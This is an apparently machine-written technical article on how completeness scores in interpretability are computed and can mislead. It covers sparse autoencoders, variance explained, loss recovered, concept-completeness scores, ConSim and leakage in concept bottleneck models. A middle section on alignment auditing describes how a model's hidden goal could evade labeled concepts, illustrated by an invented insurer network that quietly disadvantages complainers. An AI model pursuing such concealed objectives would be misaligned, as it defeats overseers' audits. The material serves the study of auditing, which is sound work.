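# Measuring how much of a neural network's computation a set of labeled concepts explains

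## What it means to explain a percentage of a network

A completeness score measures how much of a neural network's internal computation an explanation accounts for. To produce the explanation, a researcher finds patterns inside a trained network that seem to stand for concepts such as French text, the name Mary, or an apology, and lists them with a short description of each. The researcher then reports that the list explains 70, 90, or 99 percent of the computation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations. Behavioral testing, by contrast, looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

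### Activations, features and labels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position.

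The model uses its last activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%.

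The 768 numbers come without names. Most methods for naming what they hold start from the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all 768 numbers, and that an activation *h* is roughly a sum of such patterns, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is the direction for concept *i* and αᵢ is its strength on the current input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

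It would be simpler to name the individual numbers (the neurons), and early work tried this. The trouble is that one neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. The standard explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case. Take two concepts that are each rarely present and a single number to store them in. Let the first concept add 1 and the second subtract 1. A positive value then means the first, a negative value the second, and the code fails only when both occur together and cancel. If each is independently present on one input in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. The price is that the one neuron now responds to both. (A neuron can also respond to two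 concepts without any such crowding, simply because the directions lie at an angle to the neurons, so a mixed neuron does not prove superposition.)

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, usually several times longer than *h*, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list as ĥ. Training minimizes, in the original version,

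$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strengths, which drives most of them to zero, so each activation is reconstructed as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The remainder, *h* − ĥ, is the part of the activation that this sum leaves out. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input through sparse features, so it approximates a step of computation and not just a state.

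A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates three steps that are easy to confuse: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. On this view, a label is a hypothesis. The paper also describes the opposite route, in which researchers begin with concepts they already have and look for matching directions. Both routes produce a labeled concept set, which is a list of directions with descriptions attached.

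A good description may not exist. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Someone who had looked for a "carry the one" direction would have ended up with an incomplete list of concepts and might not have known what was missing.

### Five choices inside every score

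Many completeness scores, though not all, have the same shape:

$$\text{score}=\frac{m(\text{stand-in})-m(\text{baseline})}{m(\text{original})-m(\text{baseline})}$$

The stand-in is whatever the researcher puts in place of the real activation, and *m* measures how well the stand-in performs. The score is 1 if the stand-in does as well as the original, 0 if it does no better than the baseline, and negative if it does worse. The researcher has to choose what *m* measures, what the stand-in contains, which baseline counts as zero, and which inputs to average over. The researcher also has to decide whether to test the labels, a choice that does not appear in the formula.

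An invented case shows how much these matter. Suppose an insurer uses a network to reply to claimants' letters, and one word of each reply gives the decision, "approved" or "refused". At the layer under study, the activations vary along three independent directions. The first tracks the language of the letter and accounts for 90 percent of the variance. The second tracks the sum claimed and accounts for 9 percent. The third tracks whether the claimant has complained about the company before. It accounts for 1 percent, but the decision depends on it alone. A researcher has found and labeled only the language direction.

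If the target is the activation, the concept set scores 90 percent, the share of the variance it reconstructs. If the target is the loss, the researcher runs the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, which is called splicing. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.0 nats, splicing gives 2.5, and replacing the whole activation with its average gives 4.0. Splicing then recovers 1.5 of the 2.0 nats lost by averaging, so the score is 75 percent. If the target is the decision, the score falls to 50 percent. With the complaint direction fixed at its average, the network approves every claimant, while the intact network refuses half of them, so the two agree on half of the letters, no better than chance.

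The other choices move the numbers just as easily:

- Add the sum claimed to the stand-in, and variance explained rises to 99 percent while agreement on the decision stays at 50.
- Take as baseline an activation of all zeros, which is further from anything the network normally holds and gives a loss of, say, 7.0. The same splicing run now closes 4.5 nats out of 5.0, and loss recovered goes from 75 to 90 percent without any change in the explanation.
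- Average only over letters from people who have never complained, all of whom the intact network approves, and agreement on the decision is 100 percent.
- Suppose that the "language" direction in fact tracks the country on the postmark. Every score above stays exactly as it was.

So "90 percent explained" has no meaning until the choices behind it are stated. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes part of this explicit by treating a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples.

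The baseline problem also arises in practice. Barez and colleagues list zeros, the mean activation and random noise as baselines for loss recovered. Shi and colleagues point out that some well-known benchmarks use zeros where other work argues for the mean, so their scores must be interpreted separately. Variance explained always uses the mean as its baseline. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared size of the remainder to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

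A real model shows a similar spread. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE at one layer of GPT-2 small on 2,000 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that has occurred only once. Fifteen of the features each responded strongly to one particular name in the role of recipient. The whole SAE explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the activations, and these fifteen interpretable features explained 31 percent. When Munigety deleted all fifteen at once, the model still got 98 percent of the test sentences right, so it seems to barely need them, though this doesn't test whether they would be enough on their own. The exact figures probably don't transfer, because this is a small single-author preprint that used sentences from one template, but the gap between the measures is large enough that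 this hardly matters.

In the same experiment, the features' effect on the output depended on the choice of inputs. Munigety reworded the sentences ("After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to") and found that the features still responded strongly to their names. But deleting a single feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.42 logits on average, compared with 0.89 on the original wording. (Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.) A description can therefore still match what activates a feature when the feature's effect on the output has fallen by about half.

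The conclusions a score can support also depend on the target. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. The lowest claim is that some decoder can extract the feature from the activation, and the highest is that the account predicts what the network will do under changes that nobody fitted it to. Functional substitution, the claim that a reconstruction can replace the activation without disturbing the model's behavior, falls in between. A good result from splicing supports that claim, but it does not show that the network itself uses these features, much less that their labels are right. Checking the labels requires a separate test, such as whether a language model can predict from the description alone when the feature will be active. The framework of Barez and colleagues accordingly treats completeness and human interpretability as separate dimensions with separate metrics.

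In some designs, the score does depend on the words. Munigety describes one, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in text and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The variance explained is therefore a score for the description. Even so, the text can contain false statements about the input, and these do not become less frequent with training.

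### Unexplained fractions do not share a denominator

One might hope to avoid these problems by comparing the unexplained fractions that different research groups publish, on the assumption that the smallest fraction belongs to the most complete explanation.

Shi and colleagues found that published figures for "dark matter" measure three different quantities. Some papers report the share of total activation variance that the reconstruction fails to capture. Others trace paths of influence through a graph of features, from the input tokens to the output, and report the share of total weighted influence that passes through a remainder at some point. A third figure is the share of attempted prompts for which the researchers judged their own explanation satisfying. A network could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others, and there is no way to convert one into another. The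 published values range from around a third to around three quarters, but ranking them would be a mistake because they measure different things.

### What would count as an unrecognized goal

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from people who want to check a model's motives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes alignment auditing, in which investigators try to find out whether a model that appears to behave well is pursuing a hidden objective. It distinguishes the question of whether such an objective exists from the harder question of what it is. Observing the model's behavior gives only limited evidence here. Barez and colleagues write that evidence from inside the model is most needed in cases such as detecting intentions that do not show in the outputs and showing that a capability is absent, since behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

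An auditor with a set of labeled concepts can check the labels for anything sinister. Finding nothing is informative only to the extent that the list is complete, which the percentage is meant to measure. The auditor would like to argue that the list covers nearly everything and contains no hidden goal, so there is little room for one. Whether any percentage can support this argument is disputed, but the argument first requires a definition of what might be hidden.

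"Goal" is hard to define for this purpose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that methods that search for goals inside a model assume goals are distinct internal states. It concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that any figure reflects how well some formal model fits the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does offer a formal measure, but one relative to a utility function, or a family of them, that the investigator supplies. The paper notes that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can be chosen afterward to fit the behavior. To avoid this, it defines utility over variables other than the system's own actions, such as states of the world the system acts on.

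A definition for auditing can be more modest than either. An unrecognized goal is computation that steers the model's outputs toward some outcome and that no label in the concept set describes, whether or not the network "wants" anything. To test for one, the auditor states the outcome as a condition of the world and not as a list of the model's own actions, intervenes on the suspected computation, and checks whether the outputs lead to that outcome less often across varied situations. The situations must vary because a goal can look like a simple rule in any one of them. If the insurer's network only refuses people who have complained, it is following a rule. If it refuses them where it can, loses their paperwork where it can't, and does neither once someone deletes the complaint direction, it is steering toward having fewer complainers among the customers.

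A goal can be missing from the labels for several reasons. Its computation may lie in the part of the activation that no feature reconstructs, and a completeness score gives at least some evidence about that possibility. It may also lie in a feature that the dictionary contains but somebody has mislabeled, as with the postmark. Or it may be spread over many features, each with a correct and harmless label, that amount to a goal only in combination. In the last two cases, the goal could be present even if the unexplained fraction were zero.

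## Concept-completeness scores

A concept-completeness score measures how many correct decisions a network can still reach when the researcher discards everything in the activation except the concept scores. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the score for classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of several classes. Because the score is based on decisions, it would show that the language of a letter accounts for none of the decisions in the insurer's network, even though it accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

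### From concept scores to a decision

The method splits a trained network at some layer. The lower part turns an input *x* into an activation *h*, and the upper part *U* turns *h* into a probability for each class, so the whole network is *f*(*x*) = *U*(*h*). An input usually has several parts, such as patches of an image or ten-word stretches of a review, and each part has its own activation.

A concept is a vector of length one in activation space. The researcher takes the inner product of each part's activation with each concept vector, which is large when the two point the same way. Any value below a threshold β becomes zero, since a low inner product shows only that the concept is absent. The researcher then divides each part's list of values by its Euclidean norm. With β at 0.2, for example, inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0 and 0.3, and after the division 0.89, 0 and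 0.45. Together, the lists for all the parts form the concept scores *v*(*x*).

From here on the original activation plays no role. The researcher trains a map *g* that turns the concept scores into a stand-in activation, and feeds the stand-in to the upper part, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts *g* so that the upper part picks the correct class as often as possible. The completeness score is then

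$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\left[y=\arg\max U(g(v(x)))\right]-a_r}{P\left[y=\arg\max f(x)\right]-a_r}$$

where *y* is the correct class, *a*ᵣ is the accuracy of random guessing, and the supremum means the best accuracy that any *g* can reach. In practice, Yeh and colleagues let *g* be a small network with 500 hidden units. They could have trained a fresh classifier on the concept scores instead, but it would have had little to do with the network they wanted to explain. Keeping *U* fixed ties the score to that network, and it is also much cheaper.

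In an example from Yeh and colleagues, an input has ten yes-or-no features, each independently present half of the time, and the network answers yes if an odd number are present (the XOR function). All ten features together score 1, but any nine score 0, because without the tenth the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the listed concepts are irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues contrast the completeness score with TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive the output is to a small step along a concept direction. Ten concepts can all get high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to predict the network's output.

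### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to discover concepts. They trained the concept directions together with *g* and added a term that favors directions close to their nearest training examples and far from each other. The term is meant to make the concepts recognizable to people, because accuracy alone does not favor recognizable directions.

They first tested this on a problem with a known answer. They drew images containing up to 15 kinds of shape and gave each image 15 yes-or-no labels that depended on only five of the kinds, through rules such as "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present". Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two of five methods. All eight students who judged the new method identified all five relevant shapes.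 Students identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance, and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier concept-discovery method.

On real data, nobody knows the right concepts, so the evidence is weaker. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts photographs from the dataset Animals with Attributes into 50 kinds of animal with 90 percent accuracy. The method returned 70 concepts, or 53 after they removed near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a tenfold range of weights on the readability term. One concept, grass, matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, so the network seems to recognize these animals partly by their background.

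The best-known figure comes from film reviews on the site IMDB, where four concepts scored 0.97. The network correctly classifies 90 percent of the reviews as positive or negative, and chance is 50 percent, so the concepts recover an accuracy of about 88.8 percent. The high score is less surprising given that the network makes a single yes-or-no decision and the four concepts are two kinds of complaint and two kinds of approval. Anything else the network computes about a film, such as its genre, does not lower the score unless it affects that decision.

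Yeh and colleagues checked that the concepts influence the network. For one concept at a time, they appended five typical phrases to every test review and measured the average output, where 1 means positive. The average was 0.516 without added phrases. Blunt complaints such as "wasting my time" lowered it to 0.103 and milder ones to 0.364, while the two approving concepts raised it to 0.594 and 0.678.

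### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, gives each concept a share of the completeness score. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a set *C* of *m* concepts, the share of concept *i* is

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\left[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\right]$$

The bracket is how much the score rises when the researcher adds concept *i* to a set *S*. The factor in front averages this rise over every order of adding the concepts. No other rule for dividing the score among the concepts has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of each score's shares.

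In the film-review experiment, the shares were 0.280 for blunt complaints, 0.306 for mild complaints, and 0.174 and 0.141 for the positive concepts. They add up to 0.90 rather than the 0.97 required by the first property, possibly because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression. The blunt-complaint concept moved the output most but has a smaller share than the mild-complaint concept. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the mild-complaint concept covers weakly negative reviews that the blunt-complaint concept misses.

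Concepts can get the same shares whether or not the explanation depends on each of them, a difference that matters to an auditor. In the XOR example, the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the ten concepts is added. Each concept is last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 0.1. If the ten concepts were instead copies of one concept that determines the answer on its own, only the first one added would raise the score, and each would again get 0.1. Removing any one copy would leave the score unchanged, whereas removing any one concept in the XOR example would reduce it to 0.

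### One concept worked by hand

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no model, nobody needs to train *g*. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived the best achievable agreement directly. Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, both for the model's output *f*(*x*) and for the concept *c*(*x*). Then

$$A=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\left|\,\mathbb E\left[f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell\right]\right|\cdot P(c(x)=\ell)$$

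*g*'s only input is whether the concept is present, so the best it can do is output the model's more common answer in each of the two cases.

Suppose the concept is present in half of the inputs, and the model outputs yes for 90 percent of the inputs with it and 20 percent of those without it. The average output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the concept and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 without it. The formula gives ½ + ½(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.85. This matches the accuracy of guessing yes when the concept is present, which is right 90 percent of the time, and no when it is absent, which is right 80 percent of the time. With chance at 0.5, the normalized score is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

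With chance as the baseline, the same formula can give a high score to a concept that carries no information about the output. If a model outputs yes for 95 percent of inputs whether or not the concept is present, always guessing yes gives an agreement of 0.95 and a normalized score of 0.90. The best constant guess would be a fairer baseline. It would lower this score to 0 and the 0.70 above to 0.67, since that model outputs yes for 55 percent of all inputs. When a model shows a behavior only rarely, the score depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline.

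Feng and colleagues interpret completeness as a measure of sufficiency, meaning how far the concept determines the output. They show that a version of TCAV measures something closer to necessity, meaning how regularly the concept is present when the model gives the output. For example, being a cat is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient, because there are other breeds.

### Correct answers and the model's answers

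The derivation by Feng and colleagues differs from the original score by Yeh and colleagues only in comparing the recovered decisions with the model's own outputs instead of the correct classes. Feng and colleagues made this change because whether a borrower repaid a loan has no bearing on how the borrower's profession influenced the model that granted it.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a classifier and the stand-in built from concepts each get 90 percent of reviews right. The completeness score is then 1, but if the two make their mistakes on different reviews, they disagree on 20 percent of all reviews. The score can even exceed 1, because *g* learns from the correct answers and may fix some of the network's errors. An auditor cares most about the cases the model gets wrong, and in those cases matching the model's answer does not raise the score.

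Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, propose a variant without this defect. Their model completeness error compares outputs with outputs:

$$\text{MCE}=\inf_q\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-q(C(x))\|^2}$$

Here *C*(*x*) is whatever the concepts retain about the input, and *q* can be any function. An error of zero means the concepts contain enough information to recover the outputs on the chosen distribution of inputs. The error is in the units of the output and has no baseline, so we can't express it as a percentage.

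Kůr and colleagues also relate it to reconstruction. If a decoder rebuilds the activation from the concepts, then

$$\text{MCE}\le\text{FE}\le L\cdot\text{RE}$$

where RE is the reconstruction error, FE is the error in the outputs after splicing, and *L* is the most by which the upper part can magnify a change in the activation. They tested the second inequality on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with five ways of extracting concepts. The output error was only about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and a tenth of it one stage earlier, mostly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions to which the output is not very sensitive. That is reassuring about typical errors. It is no guarantee, because a reconstruction error that did lie along the most sensitive direction could reach the bound.

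### Enough random directions always score 1

By the inequality above, a perfect reconstruction has a completeness error of zero, but it can be achieved without understanding the network. Suppose we draw *d* random directions in a layer with *d* dimensions. They are almost certainly linearly independent, so the matrix *R* with these directions as rows has an inverse. The inner products with the activation are *s* = *Rh*, and setting *g*(*s*) = *R*⁻¹*s* returns *h* exactly. The upper part then receives the true activation and produces its usual output, so the directions score 1 whatever concepts they are labeled with.

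The thresholding and normalizing in Yeh and colleagues' score make this only slightly harder. The threshold removes negative inner products, but when β is 0, as it is for their animal photographs, adding the opposite of every random direction recovers them, because each pair of thresholded values preserves the full inner product. Dividing by the length discards the size of the activation, but Yeh and colleagues have already scaled activations to length one, so this loses nothing further. So 2*d* meaningless directions would be enough.

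Nobody would publish a concept set of that size, and the argument does not apply exactly to sets of four or 53 concepts, but it still partly applies well below *d*. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) made 100 random cuts through the 784-dimensional space of handwritten-digit images and labeled each image by which side of each cut it fell on. They trained one network to predict these labels and another to classify the digit as even or odd from those predictions. The second network was right 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a network given the image itself. On a scale where chance is 0 and the full model is 1, these 100 meaningless concepts score about 0.87.

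A completeness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of concepts and, preferably, the score of the same number of random directions. Researchers also make this comparison with random directions for sparse autoencoders. Yeh and colleagues knew that a set of concepts could score highly and still make no sense to people, so they included a readability term and a user study. Later work tends to add a separate test of the descriptions. *ConSim* (2025) still reports the original score for text classifiers, but its main test is whether the explanation helps a language model predict the classifier's output.

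### What leaks through a concept score

Random cuts do this well partly because of leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not contain. Researchers have studied leakage mostly in concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes these as networks trained to predict a set of named concepts first and then to predict the class from those concept predictions alone. Because of leakage, the named concepts may be incomplete even though all the information used to predict the class passes through their scores.

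Mahinpei and colleagues showed why it doesn't by training a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true labels couldn't distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network did so with 69 percent accuracy using the two predicted probabilities. It could do this because a predicted probability also reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, and the second network can use such differences.

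Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues resembles an incomplete concept set. The correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had room for only two of the three concepts. The true values of two concepts allow at most 75 percent accuracy, because the two agree and determine the answer only half of the time, and otherwise the answer depends on the third. When both stages were trained jointly, however, accuracy rose above 90 percent because the two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept. For a perfect model, this leakage would raise the completeness score of the two concepts from 0.5 to above 0.8. Anyone who relied on the higher score would conclude that the concept set was nearly complete, even though it lacked one of three equally important concepts.

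Converting the scores to yes-or-no values only partly solves the problem, since the 100 random concepts still allowed 78 percent accuracy in that form. Adding a spare unit to the bottleneck to capture the missing concept did not work, because the unit did not reliably align with that concept across training runs.

The method of Yeh and colleagues has the features that encourage leakage, since its scores are continuous above the threshold and it trains the concept directions jointly with *g*. The score of 0.97 for film reviews is not enough by itself to determine how much of the recovered accuracy comes from the concepts as a person would understand them. Some evidence suggests that a flexible *g* need not matter much in itself. Kůr and colleagues found that free-form maps from concepts to outputs reduced the error by at most about 9 percent compared with the ordinary decoder. That result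 was for layers of ResNet-50 after which the remaining computation is linear, so earlier layers could behave differently.

Several groups now measure leakage directly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the continuous scores ĉ give about the class *y* once the yes-or-no values *c* are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

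where *H* is the uncertainty that remains. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class, and counts any advantage of the predicted concepts as leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates what a concept score gives away about the class from what it gives away about other concepts.

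These measures have a blind spot too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the last pair to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concept-to-class leakage of 0.052, two more elaborate designs had about twice as much, and a fourth, called ECBM, had 0.002. ECBM looks almost perfectly clean, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. (The figures come from a single training run, but this explanation does not depend on them.)

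### Bottlenecks with a bypass

Many bottleneck models now make up for an incomplete list of concepts by adding a residual, or side channel. This path carries unlabeled information past the named concepts, so accuracy depends much less on the quality of the list. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, point out that the residual also brings leakage, and they tested three ways of keeping its contents separate from the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats a bypass simply as a direct route for leakage, but notes that a model can lose a great deal of accuracy without it.

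Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such models rely on the bypass with a Sidechannel Independence Score. They replace the bypass with a value that does not depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits themselves and completely determine the sum. Any measure of what the concepts could explain would give them a perfect score on this task, even though the models relied on the unlabeled bypass.

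Sometimes the bypass compensates for a limitation of the last step rather than a gap in the concept list. A linear last step cannot compute XOR from two concepts, so the bypass has to supply the combination. But Debot and Marra also found heavy reliance on the bypass in models that didn't need it for this reason. When they penalized that reliance during training, the models came to depend mostly on the concepts, often with little loss of accuracy. Two models with the same concept list and almost the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much of their computation the list explains. For example, a linear model judging whether faces look young was 84.75 percent accurate with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it, but the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair.

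Milder methods also discourage use of the bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches it off at random during training so that the model learns to rely more on the concepts, though in tests by Debot and Marra this reduced reliance on the bypass only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the residual statistically linked to the concepts, so that when a person corrects a concept, the residual shifts as well. This makes corrections more effective, but the residual then repeats part of what the concepts already contain, so its contribution to the predictions no longer measures what the concept list is missing.

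## Variance explained and loss recovered

A concept-completeness score needs a classifier with a correct answer for each input, but language models predict the next token. Researchers therefore score their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by variance explained and loss recovered. Variance explained measures how closely the SAE's reconstruction matches the original activation. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces that activation.

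### Variance explained and the number of active features

Write *h* for the activation, ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation. Then

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Many papers report the ratio on the right, under the name fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or normalized mean squared error.

The score means little without L0, the average number of features active on a token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Enough random directions always give a completeness score of 1 for much the same reason. A small L0 is not enough by itself, because an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token by having a separate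 feature for every activation that ever occurs. Such a dictionary would list the data without explaining it. Two variance figures are therefore comparable only at a similar L0 and dictionary size.

Between these extremes, each additional active feature improves the reconstruction but lengthens the explanation of a token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of dictionaries for its open models, includes versions with 50 and with 100 active features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-8B, leaving out a small group of extreme tokens that would have distorted the measurements. Increasing the number of active features from 50 to 100 raised variance explained from 76 to 79 percent at layer 7, from 67 to 72 percent at layer 18, and from 72 to 76 percent at layer 30.

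Some of the unexplained variance may come from shrinkage rather than missing concepts. The original training objective penalizes feature strengths, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 1 and the penalty weight λ is also 1. Training then minimizes (1 − *z*)² + *z*, where *z* is the SAE's estimate of the strength, and the minimum is at *z* = ½. The SAE has found the right feature but leaves a quarter of the activation's squared size unexplained. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage. The gated SAE applies the penalty only to the decision about which features are active, not to their strengths. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest features.

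### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In many language models, a single direction dominates because a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. These values, called massive activations, cause attention heads to attend strongly to those tokens, and they can be almost the same whatever the text is about.

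Let *w* be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}=w\cdot\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}}+(1-w)\cdot\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 99.9 percent. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs there that reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The SAEs miss 33 percent of the variance in the other directions, but those directions hold only about 0.11 percent of the total, so the second term is 0.04 percent and the SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the variance overall. The same effect probably accounts for much of Munigety's figure of 99.7 percent for GPT-2 small, since the dominant direction holds 97 percent of the variance in the middle of that model.

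Extreme tokens can distort variance explained in either direction. *Qwen-Scope* left activations with extremely large norms out of training. When Delisle and Tan scored one of the resulting SAEs at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, variance explained was −2 percent on all tokens and 76 percent after they removed the most extreme 0.8 percent. At layer 30, removing a similar share lowered the score from 93 to 72 percent.

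The length of the test passages also affects variance explained. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, on text cut into pieces of different lengths. Variance explained was 97.6 percent for pieces of 128 tokens, 93.7 for 512 and 88.1 for 2,049. The score fell because text cut into longer pieces contains fewer first tokens, so the easy direction accounts for less of the total variance. Outside that direction, the score rose slightly, from 80.6 to 82.2 percent.

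Simple remedies include leaving out the extreme tokens, scaling every activation to the same length first, or reporting the score outside the dominant direction. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 scale the activations. For one of them, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction on the original activations, but 1.03 times after scaling. Without at least one of these precautions, a published variance figure is hard to interpret.

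### Splicing and loss recovered

A reconstruction can return most of the variance and still omit what the model uses, like the complaint direction in the insurer's network. Splicing tests for this. The researcher splices in the SAE's reconstruction at every position of ordinary text and records the model's average loss. Loss recovered compares this with the loss of the intact model and the loss under an ablation baseline:

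$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the activation with zeros to get the ablated loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) do the same in *SAEBench*, a common set of tests for SAEs.

Splicing detects differences that variance explained misses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B with a target of either 80 or 160 active features. The higher target barely changed variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions after splicing. Splicing also harmed the predictions much more in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, although variance explained remained substantial throughout.

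The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, and splicing in an SAE raises it to 2.2. Replacing the activation with its mean gives a loss of 5.0, and replacing it with zeros gives 10.0. The table also includes a much worse SAE, with a spliced loss of 3.0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, or the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same loss.

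| What the model runs on | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Recovered, zero baseline | Recovered, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 2.0 | 7.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Good SAE | 2.2 | 9.0 | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| Poor SAE | 3.0 | 20.1 | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Mean activation | 5.0 | 148 | 62.5% | 0% |
| Zeros | 10.0 | 22,026 | 0% | −167% |

The good SAE adds 0.2 nats of loss, which raises perplexity by 22 percent, whichever baseline the researcher picks. The baseline only changes the loss gap that the 0.2 nats are divided by. They are 2.5 percent of the 8-nat gap between the intact model and zero ablation, and 6.7 percent of the 3-nat gap between the intact model and mean ablation.

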